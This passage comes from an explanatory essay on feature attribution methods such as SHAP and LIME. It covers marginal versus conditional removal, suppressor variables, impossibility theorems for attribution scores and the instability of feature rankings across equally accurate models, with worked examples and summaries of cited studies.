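Both models output 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1), the only cases that occur, so no data from this source could show which is better. But g outputs 11 at (1, 0) and −10 at (0, 1). With marginal removal, its scores at (1, 1) are 5.5 for x₁ and −5 for x₂, compared with 1/2 and 0 for f. Conditional removal gives 1/4 to each feature in both models. Frye and colleagues prove more generally that models that agree on the data always get the same conditional scores but can get different marginal ones.

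They also showed that marginal removal can give wrong explanations in a task where the right one seems clear. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features. In a normal point, all the features were close to 0 or all were close to 1. In the 1% of points that were outliers, the first five features were close to 0 and the other fifteen close to 1, or the reverse. They trained detectors that found every outlier without error, and counted an explanation as correct if the first five features had the five highest scores. With marginal removal, a quarter of the explanations were wrong when the data had very little noise, and two thirds were wrong at the highest noise level. Conditional removal made far fewer errors.

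Marginal removal caused this by combining values from points near 0 with values from points near 1, which produced new outliers that the detector reacted to. The researchers knew the expected answer from how they had made the outliers, not from looking inside each detector. Still, it would be strange to explain an outlier mainly by a feature that agrees with most of the others.

### LIME's altered copies

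LIME has the same weakness because it also changes features independently. In *A Modified Perturbed Sampling Method for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanation*, Shi, Zhang and Fan (2020) criticise LIME for ignoring correlations between features when it makes altered copies of the input. Giving more weight to copies closer to the original does not solve the problem. In the two-column example, (1, 0) differs from (1, 1) in one feature and (0, 0) differs in two, so LIME gives the impossible input (1, 0) more weight than (0, 0), the only other input that occurs.

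In *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, Rahnama and Boström (2019) used LIME to explain a classifier's output for 717 newsgroup posts, then compared LIME's altered copies of each post with similar posts from the training data. With samples of only 20, a statistical test found a difference between the two groups for all 717 posts. The classifier's outputs also differed detectably between the groups for 72% of the posts. These differences show that LIME's scores describe the classifier's behaviour on a kind of text it was not trained on. They don't prove that the scores were wrong, since deleting words is bound to produce unusual text.

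Relying on unrealistic inputs also leaves both LIME and marginal SHAP open to deliberate deception by someone who wants a model's explanations to mislead.

### What counts as using a feature

Rozenfeld accepts that marginal removal can produce impossible inputs, but he regards this as a practical problem that better data or a model that extrapolates better could reduce. He thinks conditional removal is flawed in principle.

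Marginal removal correctly identifies which inputs cause the prediction in both models above. The model f ignores x₂, and g depends heavily on it, which anyone can confirm by entering (1, 0). But g's dependence on x₂ will never affect a real case as long as the two columns stay equal. Frye and colleagues are interested in the information that a model relies on, and x₁ and x₂ carry exactly the same information, so for them it hardly matters which column appears in the formula.

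The dispute is therefore about whether an explanation should cover a model's behaviour on inputs outside the data. It clearly should if such inputs might occur later, for example if a sensor breaks and one of two matching columns goes to zero. The model g would then fail badly, and its large marginal scores would have been a useful warning. If such inputs are physically impossible, the same scores are a distraction.

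Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, looked for a middle way. Blöbaum and Minorics had also worked on the paper with Janzing. They now accepted the objection to unrealistic inputs, but they still held that conditional removal gives credit to features merely for being correlated. Their method sets the kept inputs as marginal removal does, then discards any combination outside a region Z of realistic inputs:

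v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X in Z].

This makes the scores independent of the model's behaviour outside Z, and less sensitive to correlations than conditional scores. But the method can't fully separate features that are almost duplicates. In the two-column example, (1, 1) is the only realistic input in which either feature is 1, so the method gives each feature 1/4, as conditional removal does.

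### True to the model or true to the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that neither rule is right in general. Marginal removal is "true to the model" because it credits only features the model uses. Conditional removal is "true to the data" because it also credits features correlated with those.

They tested the first half of this claim on data from LendingClub, a company that arranges loans between individuals. They trained a linear model to predict whether borrowers would default, then ranked each applicant's features by score. They replaced up to ten features with their average values, one by one from the top of the ranking. The predicted risk fell much further when the ranking came from marginal removal.

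This result follows almost directly from the algebra. In a linear model, a feature's marginal score equals the change in the model's raw output from replacing that feature with its average. The test confirms that marginal scores are suitable for finding which inputs change the output, which is what an engineer needs when debugging a model. If a model has learned to use a column it should ignore, marginal removal can single out that column, whereas conditional removal would spread the credit over every column correlated with it.

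But the experiment changed only the data entered into the model. In reality, paying off a debt may also change an applicant's savings and number of open accounts, and all of these changes would affect the model's prediction. The fall in predicted risk also doesn't show whether the applicant would become more likely to repay.

### Finding proxies for a protected trait

Conditional removal can be more useful than marginal removal for finding proxies, which are features that stand in for something the model doesn't receive. Suppose a lender deletes the ethnicity column before training. The marginal score of ethnicity will be zero for every applicant, even if the predictions correlate closely with ethnicity. Conditional removal can still give ethnicity a nonzero score if the analyst's data include it.

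For instance, Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict who would die within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, but conditional removal still gave it a score because it is correlated with features the model did use.

Frye and colleagues found a similar contrast in a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. They compared it with a second model that no longer relied on the sex column but made the same predictions for 98.5% of people. Averaged over the data, the marginal score for sex in the second model was zero. The conditional scores were similar for both models, which better reflects how little people's predictions had changed.

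However, a conditional score for a protected trait does not prove discrimination. Suppose that the lender whose applicants live in the north or south of a city now gives its model both postcode and income, but the model uses only income. For a northern applicant with a high income, the prediction is 0.9, compared with an average of 0.765. The scores are as follows.

| | Income | Postcode |
|---|---|---|
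| Marginal removal | +0.135 | 0 |
| Conditional removal | +0.0975 | +0.0375 |

If postcode were the protected trait, its positive conditional score would correctly show that the predictions favour northerners. But it would not show whether the model uses income as a stand-in for postcode or because income affects repayment, which is the reason in this example. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge other ways to find proxies, such as checking directly which features correlate with the trait. This is often simpler, because conditional scores are hard to compute.

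The conditional distribution is hard to estimate because most datasets contain few or no cases that match the kept values. Chen, Covert and colleagues give the example of a person who is 5.879 feet tall. Hardly anyone else in the data will have exactly that height, and matching on several features at once is harder still. Analysts can average over people of similar height, assume that the features follow a bell curve, or train another model to fill in the gaps. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) applies large pretrained models for tables to the task. All of these approaches introduce errors, and outside simple simulations analysts usually can't tell how large the errors are, because they don't know the true conditional distribution.

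### What the scores leave open about the outcome

The phrase "true to the data" may suggest that conditional scores reveal what causes the outcome, but they measure how well features predict it. Frye and colleagues show this for an ideal model, one whose output is the true probability of the outcome given all the features. In that case the conditional formula reduces to

v(S) = P(Y | X_S = x_S),

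which is the probability of the outcome among people who happen to have the values x_S. It is not the probability after someone sets those values.

They checked this with survey data, using people's answers about ten other drugs to predict whether they had taken LSD. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten answers and measured how much each answer improved accuracy. These improvements matched the averaged conditional scores of a single model that used all ten. Knowing that someone has taken magic mushrooms can make the LSD prediction more accurate even if taking mushrooms doesn't cause LSD use.

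For an ideal model, the marginal formula more closely resembles a causal calculation because it averages the probability of the outcome over the other features, as an analyst does when adjusting for a confounder. The result is a causal effect only if the other features account for every common cause and none of them is an effect of the feature under study. These are strong conditions, but the lender's model with both inputs meets them, and marginal removal correctly gives postcode a score of zero. If the model receives only postcode, as in the original example, there is nothing else to adjust for, and both rules give postcode a positive score.

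Chen and colleagues report an experiment in which conditional removal was better than marginal removal at identifying causes. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response by summing the activity of 40 randomly chosen genes and adding noise. They trained a Lasso model, which tends to keep only one gene from a correlated group. At every point in the ranking, more of the 40 genes had appeared with conditional scores than with marginal scores. If the Lasso model uses the wrong gene from a group, marginal removal gives no credit to the right one, whereas conditional removal shares the credit among the correlated genes.

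The same sharing gives credit to genes that have no effect, so the result supports using conditional scores to choose candidates for laboratory tests, not to identify causes. The simulation also favoured these scores because the measured genes were the only systematic influence on the response. In real patients, an unmeasured aspect of the disease could affect both a gene's activity and the response to the drug, and the gene would then score well without being a cause. The researchers also got about equally good results by applying marginal removal to a different linear model, Elastic Net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. Fitting it took seconds, while estimating the conditional scores took six hours.

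Cickovic and Serafino's *Explainability in machine learning* suggests that even mild correlations can make scores a poor guide to what drives the outcome. It is a June 2026 post on Bank Underground, a blog where Bank of England staff give their own views. Cickovic and Serafino generated data with 50 features and an outcome that was a weighted sum of them plus noise. They trained four kinds of model and ranked the features with four methods, including LIME and SHAP. When the features were independent, the rankings almost perfectly matched the true weights. When the features had a median correlation of about 0.20, the typical rank correlation with the truth fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and it was negative in some of the 500 runs.

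Cickovic and Serafino compared the scores from these methods with the weights that generated the data, not with what each model had learned. A model trained on correlated features may rely on the wrong ones and still predict well, and a faithful explanation of that model should differ from the true weights. The low agreement could therefore come from the models, the explanation methods or both, so it does not quite show, as they conclude, that these methods can obscure what drives a model's behaviour. It is stronger evidence against using the scores to rank influences on the outcome.

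They recommend giving each group of correlated features a single score, and Aas and colleagues also propose combining the scores of dependent features. Grouping removes much of the disagreement between the two rules. In the two-column example, the pair gets 1/2 under either rule, for both f and g. In the lender's model with both inputs, income and postcode together get +0.135 under either rule, although only income affects repayment.

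## Theory: features that help the model but are unrelated to the outcome

Correlated features cause another problem, which neither removal rule solves. A model can rely heavily on a feature that carries no information about the outcome by itself. Such a feature, called a suppressor variable, helps the model by cancelling noise in another feature, as breakfast did in the glucose example.

### A model that subtracts noise

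Suppose the outcome z is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and a noise term η is −2, 0 or 2, also with equal probability and regardless of z. A model receives two features:

x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η.

The best model is f = x₁ − x₂, which recovers z exactly. A model with only x₁ is right two thirds of the time, because x₁ = 3 or −3 determines z, but x₁ = 1 or −1 is equally likely under both outcomes. A model with only x₂ is right half the time, no better than chance.

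Now take a case where x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, so the model's output is −1.

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients of a linear surrogate | 1 | −1 |
| Shapley values, marginal removal | +1 | −2 |
| Shapley values, conditional removal | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The surrogate gives x₂ as much weight as x₁, and marginal removal gives x₂ twice the score of x₁. Conditional removal gives the two features equal scores. In this case, the two features together determine the outcome, although neither alone would change a guess about it.

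Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the more realistic example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a model needs the patient's age to interpret the reading. Suppose the normal reading is 100 plus half the patient's age, and the disease adds 20. A reading of 140 indicates the disease in a 40-year-old, whose normal reading is 120, but is normal for an 80-year-old. A good model subtracts half the patient's age from the reading. Age therefore gets a negative score for older patients, and a doctor could wrongly conclude that ageing protects against the disease.

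### The best weights when the noise is only partly shared

In most data, one feature measures another's noise only roughly. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analysed a model of this situation. The outcome z is again −1 or +1, and the features are

x₁ = z + η₁ and x₂ = η₂.

The two noise terms follow bell curves with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and have a correlation of c. The best classifier is linear, and its weights, scaled so that their squares add up to 1, are

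w₁ = α and w₂ = −α·c·s₁/s₂, where α = 1/√(1 + (c·s₁/s₂)²).

The quantity c·s₁/s₂ is the slope of the line that best predicts the noise in x₁ from x₂, so the classifier subtracts an estimate of that noise from x₁. For a correlation of 0.5 and variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the weights on x₁ and x₂ are about 0.845 and −0.535. Using x₂ raises the classifier's accuracy from about 87% to 90%.

The suppressor can have a larger weight than x₁. With a correlation of −0.8 and variances of 1 and 0.15, its weight is more than twice as large. Analysts therefore can't exclude suppressors by looking only at the highest scores.

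### Which methods give the suppressor credit

Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for the scores that common methods give in this model. LIME's coefficients are roughly proportional to the classifier's weights, so x₂ gets a non-zero score whenever the noise terms are correlated. With marginal removal, SHAP gives x₂ a score of w₂·x₂, or −0.535·x₂ in the example.

With conditional removal, the score of x₂ also depends on x₁. When x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 0, marginal removal gives x₂ a score of 0 because its value is average, while conditional removal gives it about +0.21. Someone who knew only that x₁ was 3 would expect x₂ to be positive, which would lower the output, so learning that x₂ is 0 raises the expected output.

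Several other methods also give the suppressor credit:

- Integrated gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a reference input to the actual one.
- Permutation importance, which shuffles one column and measures how much the model's errors increase.
- Partial dependence plots, which show the average output as one feature changes.
- Counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change to the input that would reverse the decision. In this model, that change always involves x₂ if the noise terms are correlated.

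The exceptions all account for how the features vary together in the data. One is the average output among cases that share a value of x₂, which is zero for every value of x₂. Shapley values with conditional removal start from the same average, but they also count what x₂ adds once x₁ is known, which is why x₂ receives credit.

Another exception is a Shapley value that divides the model's explained variance among the features. If the analyst calculates it from the full model alone, each feature's contribution is its weight times its correlation with the outcome, which is zero for x₂. If the analyst trains a new model for every subset of features, the score for x₂ is again nonzero. Martin and Haufe point out that the zero is specific to this example and this way of calculating the score.

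### A faithfulness test with the same result

Researchers often test whether an explanation is faithful by deleting the features with the highest scores and checking whether the model's predictions get worse. For images, this test is called pixel flipping. Wilming and colleagues applied a simple version to their classifier by setting one weight at a time to zero and measuring the increase in the average squared error:

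increase for x₂ = α²·c²·s₁².

In the numerical example, the error rises by 0.143 without x₂ and by 0.690 without x₁. An explanation that highlights the suppressor therefore passes the test. This is the correct result if we want to know which features the model relies on.

### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues propose a requirement, the statistical association property, that would exclude suppressors. An attribution method has this property if it gives non-zero scores only to features that, taken alone, are statistically associated with the outcome. Scores that differ from zero only by chance do not count. An associated feature may still score zero, for example because the model ignores it. LIME and SHAP lack the property, since both give x₂ a non-zero score.

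They argue that scores without this property cannot reliably serve three purposes for which people use them.

The first is checking a model against expert knowledge. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested that a doctor could look at the symptoms LIME highlights and decide whether to trust a diagnosis. But a doctor who sees a high score for age, and knows that the disease is equally common at all ages, may reject a model that is using age correctly. A high score for a protected trait such as sex is similarly ambiguous, because the model may be using the trait to remove its influence from another feature. Deleting the trait could then make the model worse, just as removing age in the blood pressure example would cause the model to wrongly flag more older patients.

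The second purpose is scientific discovery. A researcher who treats high-scoring features as candidates for further study may waste time on features unrelated to the disease.

The third is choosing what to change in the world. Lowering x₂ changes the model's output but does not change z. Requiring the statistical association property would prevent this mistake, but not the more common one of confusing association with causation. For example, postcode in the original loan model could score high without violating the property. Haufe and colleagues therefore call the property necessary but not sufficient.

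### Simulations with known suppressors

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) tested how often the problem appears in scores calculated from data in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. For each of five signal strengths, they generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images, each 8 × 8 pixels. An image's class affected patches of pixels in the upper left and lower left corners, while a separate source of noise affected the upper left and upper right corners. The upper right corner therefore carried no information about the class, but a classifier could use it to remove noise from the upper left. All the pixels also had some correlated background noise.

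The researchers trained linear classifiers, which were almost perfectly accurate at the highest signal strength. They then measured how well each method's scores ranked pixels related to the class above unrelated pixels. On their scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

LIME levelled off at about 0.6, even when the signal was strong, and SHAP did moderately well. Some methods, including permutation importance, assigned much more importance to the upper right corner, which contained only noise, than to the lower left, which contained a clean signal. The best methods approached 1, including the "pattern" method, which scores each feature by how closely it varies with the model's output.

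These results confirm that suppressors can dominate LIME's scores, but they do not show that LIME misdescribed the classifiers. The researchers defined the correct answer by how they generated the images, not by what each classifier used. The pattern method also had an advantage, because in a linear problem it directly estimates the quantity that defines the correct answer. Wilming and colleagues do not claim that their figures apply generally, and say it is hard to estimate how much suppressors affect explanations in practice.

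### Is the score wrong if the model uses the feature?

There is an obvious reply to this criticism. The model does use x₂, so a score of zero would be unfaithful.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients with this idea as an axiom, called sensitivity. As Haufe and colleagues describe it, if an input and its reference differ in only one feature and the model's outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. Janzing and colleagues' argument for marginal removal leads to the same conclusion, because setting x₂ to a new value changes the output.

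No method can satisfy both sensitivity and the statistical association property for the model f = x₁ − x₂. The input (1, 2) and the reference (1, 0) differ only in x₂, and their outputs are −1 and 1, so sensitivity requires a non-zero score for x₂. The statistical association property requires a score of zero.

The two sides agree on the facts about x₂ but disagree about what it means for a model to use a feature. Haufe and colleagues question whether a model "uses" a suppressor when the model's output is unrelated to that suppressor across real cases. In the blood pressure model, for example, if a healthy patient becomes 20 years older, the reading rises by 10 and the model subtracts 10 more, so the output stays the same. But if someone types in an age that is 20 years too high and leaves the reading alone, the output falls by 10 even though the patient hasn't changed.

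Age is a cause of the prediction under the definition that holds the other inputs fixed, so the reply is correct. An engineer would want to know about this dependence, because a wrong date of birth in the records could lead to a wrong diagnosis. Wilming and colleagues accept that such information can help with debugging. But like the critics of marginal removal, they object that changing correlated features one at a time reveals little about how the model behaves in normal use.

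The criticism therefore applies more to readers who take a high score for age to mean that age is related to the disease than to the scores as descriptions of the model.

### Simple models have the same problem

The common suggestion to replace complex models with ones that people can read directly, such as linear models or small decision trees, does not help here. The model f = x₁ − x₂ is already very simple and its weights are visible, but x₂ has as much weight as x₁.

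Haufe and colleagues extend the point to additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature, and to sparse models, which use only a few features. A sparse model gives the analyst fewer features to investigate, but any of them could still be a suppressor. They argue that interpreting even a simple model requires knowing how the features are related in its training data. The same weights of 1 and −1 would mean something different if x₁ and x₂ were independent and each carried its own information about the outcome.

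### Scoring features by how they vary with the output

The pattern method was an early remedy for linear models. It replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output, which measures how much the two vary together:

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, f(x)).

For f = x₁ − x₂, the output always equals z. Its covariance is 1 with x₁ and 0 with x₂, so the suppressor, x₂, gets no credit.

However, like conditional removal, this method can credit features that the model does not use. It also produces one set of scores for the whole dataset, so it does not explain individual predictions.

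Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, adapted the idea to individual predictions of non-linear models. Their method, PatternLocal, starts with a linear surrogate g from a method such as LIME. It then takes real training cases, gives more weight to those near the input, and calculates

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, g(x)) / (Var(g(x)) + λ),

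where λ is a penalty that keeps the scores stable when there are few nearby cases. The surrogate comes from altered copies of the input, but the covariance comes from real data.

They illustrate it with a model that has to multiply two signals after removing shared noise from each. LIME, KernelSHAP and the model's gradient all assigned the noise feature substantial importance, while PatternLocal assigned it almost none. Their proof that the score is exactly zero uses covariances from the whole dataset, but the method uses covariances among nearby cases. In a very small neighbourhood, the cases are spread about equally in every direction, so PatternLocal returns roughly the surrogate's own weights, including the weight on the suppressor.

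### How PatternLocal performed

Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on XAI-TRIS, a set of artificial images in which classifiers must recognise shapes made of four blocks against a noisy background. In one version, neighbouring background pixels are correlated and can act as suppressors. PatternLocal located the shapes better than the other methods in two non-linear tasks, except when the shapes could move and rotate and the background was correlated. In that case, simple edge detectors did as well or better, even though they ignore the classifier.

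In another experiment, correlated noise gradually replaced independent noise. The other methods got worse while PatternLocal stayed stable, which is good evidence that it reduces the effect of suppressors.

The results were less clear for brain scans with artificial lesions. The table shows how far, on average, a method's credit would have to move to match the true lesions, as a fraction of the largest possible distance. Lower values are better.

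| Method | All scores | Only scores above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 |
| Edge detector (Laplace) | 0.131 | 0.185 |

PatternLocal was only slightly better than LIME when every score counted, and clearly worse than integrated gradients. It ranked first when the researchers kept only the highest scores, reasoning that users often look only at those. Even then, 83% of its credit fell outside the lesions, compared with 54% for integrated gradients.

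The researchers also chose each method's settings by comparing its scores with the correct answers on a separate set of images. PatternLocal had four settings to adjust and LIME had one. Someone explaining a real medical model would not have the correct answers, so PatternLocal might do worse in practice.

### Removing the correlations before training

Because suppressors depend on correlations between features, another possible remedy is whitening, which transforms the data so that the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tested five transformations of this general kind with 16 attribution methods on small XAI-TRIS images, training new classifiers on each transformed dataset.

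On average, three of the transformations brought the scores almost back to the accuracy they had with an uncorrelated background. But the improvement varied greatly between attribution methods and types of classifier, and some combinations did not improve.

Clark and colleagues also applied the transformations to the two-feature model with Gaussian noise. Only partial regression, which replaces each feature with the part that the others can't predict, reduced the suppressor's weight to zero. They note that this result will not hold with more features. Partial regression was also one of the two least effective transformations on the images.

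Even in the two-feature model, partial regression still uses the suppressor. With the earlier numbers, it replaces x₁ with x₁ − 0.632·x₂, which is the best classifier up to a change of scale. The trained weight on x₂ is zero only because x₂ was already subtracted from the first feature before training. Whitening also can't explain an existing model, since it requires training a new one.

### Features that matter only together

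Scoring features by their individual associations has a limit of its own. Martin and Haufe illustrate it with an outcome that is the product of two independent features:

Y = X₁·X₂.

Suppose each feature is −1 or +1 with equal probability. (Martin and Haufe use 0 and 1, but then each feature alone carries some information about Y.) Given only X₁ or only X₂, Y is still equally likely to be −1 or +1, but the two features together determine Y. The pattern method gives both features a score of zero, and any method with the statistical association property must do the same. SHAP gives each feature 1/2 when both are +1, under either removal rule.

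If X₁ and X₂ cause Y, changing either one reverses the outcome. The statistical association property would therefore rule out both causes, so it is too strict a requirement for finding causes or choosing interventions. It could also hinder discovery. Haufe and colleagues themselves mention that researchers hope to use attribution methods to find diseases that depend on a complex interaction between genes, and genes that matter only in combination may show no association individually.

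One of the XAI-TRIS tasks has the same structure. Each image contains two shapes, each brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match. If all the combinations are equally common, no single pixel is associated with the class. The benchmark still treats the pixels in both shapes as the correct answer, so a method that does well on this task can't have the statistical association property.

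The product example also shows why data cannot settle whether X₂ deserves credit. Suppose instead that Y and X₂ are independent, and that X₁ is a measurement of Y whose sign X₂ sometimes reverses:

X₁ = Y·X₂.

This produces the same data, because multiplying X₁ by X₂ again gives Y. The best model is X₁·X₂ in both situations. But X₂ is a cause of Y in the first, while in the second it is only a suppressor, and changing it would not affect Y. Any method that uses only the model and its data must give X₂ the same score in both. For this reason, Martin and Haufe's alternative, cc-Shapley, requires the analyst to supply a causal graph.

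## Theory: what no attribution score can guarantee

A feature can also get the same attribution score in two models that respond to it in opposite ways near the same input. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that this can happen with any method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including SHAP.

### Completeness and linearity

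Completeness, also called local accuracy, means that the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction on some reference data.

φ₁ + … + φ_d = f(x) − E[f(X)].

Linearity concerns models that add up a separate function of each feature, f(x) = g₁(x₁) + … + g_d(x_d). A linear method gives each feature the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Together, the two properties fix the scores for every model of this kind:

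φⱼ = gⱼ(xⱼ) − E[gⱼ(Xⱼ)].

The formula depends on the function's value at the input and its average over the reference data. It does not separately account for how the function behaves just above or below the input, which users often want to know.

### Three models with the same score

Suppose a lender predicts repayment from savings alone. An applicant has 5,000 in savings, and the reference data are five customers with savings of 1,000 to 9,000. The table shows the outputs of three possible models.

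| Savings | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 7,000 | 9,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Model B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Model C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

In all three models, the attribution score for savings is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2. But saving another 2,000 would leave the applicant's prediction unchanged in model A, raise it to 0.9 in model B and lower it to 0.3 in model C.

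Now take any test that looks only at the scores and answers yes or no to the question "would saving more raise the prediction?" Suppose it answers yes with probability p when the score is +0.2. Its sensitivity is its lowest chance of a correct yes over all the models for which yes is right, and model B limits this to p. Its specificity is its lowest chance of a correct no over all the models for which no is right, and models A and C limit this to 1 − p. Therefore

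specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Answering yes at random with probability p, without looking at the scores, does exactly as well. Bilodeau and colleagues prove this inequality in general by taking two models that behave differently near an input and adjusting them away from that input until their scores match.

The question about savings is about recourse, meaning what a person could change to get a better decision. The result also applies if savings are a spurious feature. An auditor would then want to know whether the model responds to savings near this applicant, and the score can't distinguish model A, which doesn't, from model B, which does. Even a score of zero doesn't show that a model ignores savings near the applicant. If model B's outputs at 1,000 and 9,000 were 0.6 instead of 0.1, its average would be 0.6 and the score would be zero, but the model would be just as steep around the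 applicant.

### Which methods and models the theorem covers

The theorem applies only to classes of models flexible enough to behave one way near the input and another way elsewhere, such as neural networks. It does not apply to linear models, because their slope is the same everywhere, so the sign of a non-zero score gives the direction of the effect. The reference data must also include cases away from the input, because that is where the model's behavior is adjusted.

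Integrated gradients and SHAP with marginal removal are complete and linear. Bilodeau and colleagues do not settle the case of conditional removal, but the savings example applies there too, because the two removal rules are the same when there is only one feature.

The theorem doesn't cover LIME, because LIME's scores need not add up to any particular value. But LIME can still give a high score to a feature whose value makes no difference near the input, as the example of income and savings in the top quarter showed.

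Despite this theorem, a non-zero marginal SHAP score shows that the model uses the feature somewhere, because marginal SHAP gives zero to a feature that the model never uses. The theorem is also a worst-case result, so it does not imply that scores are useless for the models people actually train. But when Bilodeau and colleagues tried trained models, tests based on SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images. A gradient measures the slope at the input, which is what distinguishes the three models in the savings example.

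They advise stating the question precisely and then testing it directly by running the model on many inputs that differ in the relevant way. In the savings example, entering 7,000 would be enough. Many features and a wider neighbourhood require more runs, about 20,000 in their worked example, but the answer comes with a guarantee that the scores can't provide.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

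Direct queries settle what one model does, but they don't help when the lender retrains the model and gets one that works differently. The complaint classifier could have learned to rely on either "refund" or "please" and made the same predictions for every training message. Researchers call a set of models with similar accuracy a Rashomon set. *Can we Agree?* (2023) defines the Rashomon effect as two such models making similar predictions for the same input while the features differ in importance between them.

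Feature rankings can differ widely between models with nearly identical accuracy. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) describes ten such models. The same feature ranked first in one and 11th out of 20 in another.

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, show the same thing for the scores of a single prediction. They generated 1,000 points with four features. The first two, x₁ and x₂, had a correlation of 0.75 and played interchangeable roles in the outcome, the third had a smaller effect and the fourth had none. They trained five accurate neural networks and computed SHAP scores at a point where the features had equal values. Four networks ranked x₂ above x₁, and the other, which was the second most accurate of the five, ranked x₁ above x₂. A majority vote would have put x₂ first, although the two features had interchangeable roles in the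 process that generated the data.

### No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that this conflict has no perfect solution when features are collinear, which means that they are strongly correlated. They consider three requirements for a ranking of features by importance:

- It is faithful to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever the model gives j the higher score.
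- It is stable if it stays the same when someone retrains the model.
- It is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair. (This has nothing to do with scores adding up.)

The proof starts from two equally good models, f and f′, where feature j scores higher in f and feature k scores higher in f′. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first. Suppose it puts j first. If the ranking is stable, it also puts j first for f′, but to be faithful to f′ it must put k first, which is a contradiction. If it puts k first instead, the same argument shows that it can't be faithful to f.

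Such a pair of models must exist if j and k are interchangeable in the data. Swapping these two inputs in any model that scores them differently gives a new model that is just as accurate on average, with the scores of j and k exchanged. A training procedure that treats all columns alike is equally likely to produce either model, so two independent training runs will disagree about the order of j and k half the time, the highest possible rate.

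The proof is simple, and a computer has checked it. How much it matters in practice depends on how often real features are close enough to interchangeable, which the proof can't establish.

### How often rankings change in practice

Caraker and colleagues tested this mostly on gradient boosting, which builds small decision trees in sequence, each one correcting the errors of those before it. If two correlated features carry the same signal, whichever one the first tree happens to use absorbs the part they share. With a correlation of ρ, only a fraction 1 − ρ² of the other feature's variance is left to exploit. If importance is proportional to how often the trees use a feature, the first feature ends up more important by a factor of

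1 / (1 − ρ²),

or about 5.3 when ρ = 0.9. The measured factor at that correlation was much smaller, between 1.3 and 2.5 depending on the depth of the trees. One reason is that a single split captures only part of a feature's signal. Caraker and colleagues treat the formula as an order-of-magnitude estimate, and the impossibility proof doesn't rely on it.

The changes in order are easier to confirm. In a standard breast cancer dataset, two measures of tumour cell size, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98. Over 50 training runs, their order flipped 48% of the time. Part of the instability in this dataset came from using different test cases in each run. When the test cases stayed the same, the number of unstable pairs of features fell from 162 to 102 out of 435.

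Correlation alone does not make the ranking of two features unstable. Two other features in the same data had a correlation of 0.82, but their ranking flipped only 2% of the time because one was clearly more important. In a set of 32,581 Lending Club loans, no pair was unstable, even though age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86.

Caraker and colleagues then surveyed 77 public datasets, training 20 models on each. They called a dataset unstable if the order of at least one correlated pair of features flipped in more than 10% of the models. By this standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

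They consider 68% a conservative figure, because 20 models are too few to detect every pair that flips slightly more than 10% of the time. But the criterion also pushes the figure up, because one pair is enough to make a dataset count, even if neither feature matters much to the predictions, and datasets with more features have many more pairs. The survey is good evidence that some part of a typical ranking will change with retraining, but it doesn't show that the most important feature changes in 68% of datasets.

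Conditional removal prevents flips only if the two columns are identical. If their correlation is 0.9, two good models still make slightly different predictions, and swapping the inputs exchanges their conditional scores as well as their marginal ones.

### Averaging over many models

As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose training many models, computing each feature's importance in each one, and averaging the results. The averages for interchangeable features converge, so the analyst reports a tie. For example, if half of the complaint classifiers give "refund" 0.7 and "please" 0, and the other half do the reverse, both words average 0.35.

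This ranking is stable but no longer complete. In practice the averages are never exactly equal, so the analyst also needs a rule for declaring a tie, such as a statistical test of whether the gap is larger than what variation between models would produce by chance.

When two features differ slightly in importance, establishing their order can take many models. For the two measures of cell size, averaging 25 models reduced the flip rate only from 45% to 30%. The flip rate fell to zero with 50, but there were only 50 models to average, so this is weak evidence. By Caraker and colleagues' own formula, a flip rate of 5% would require about 120 models.

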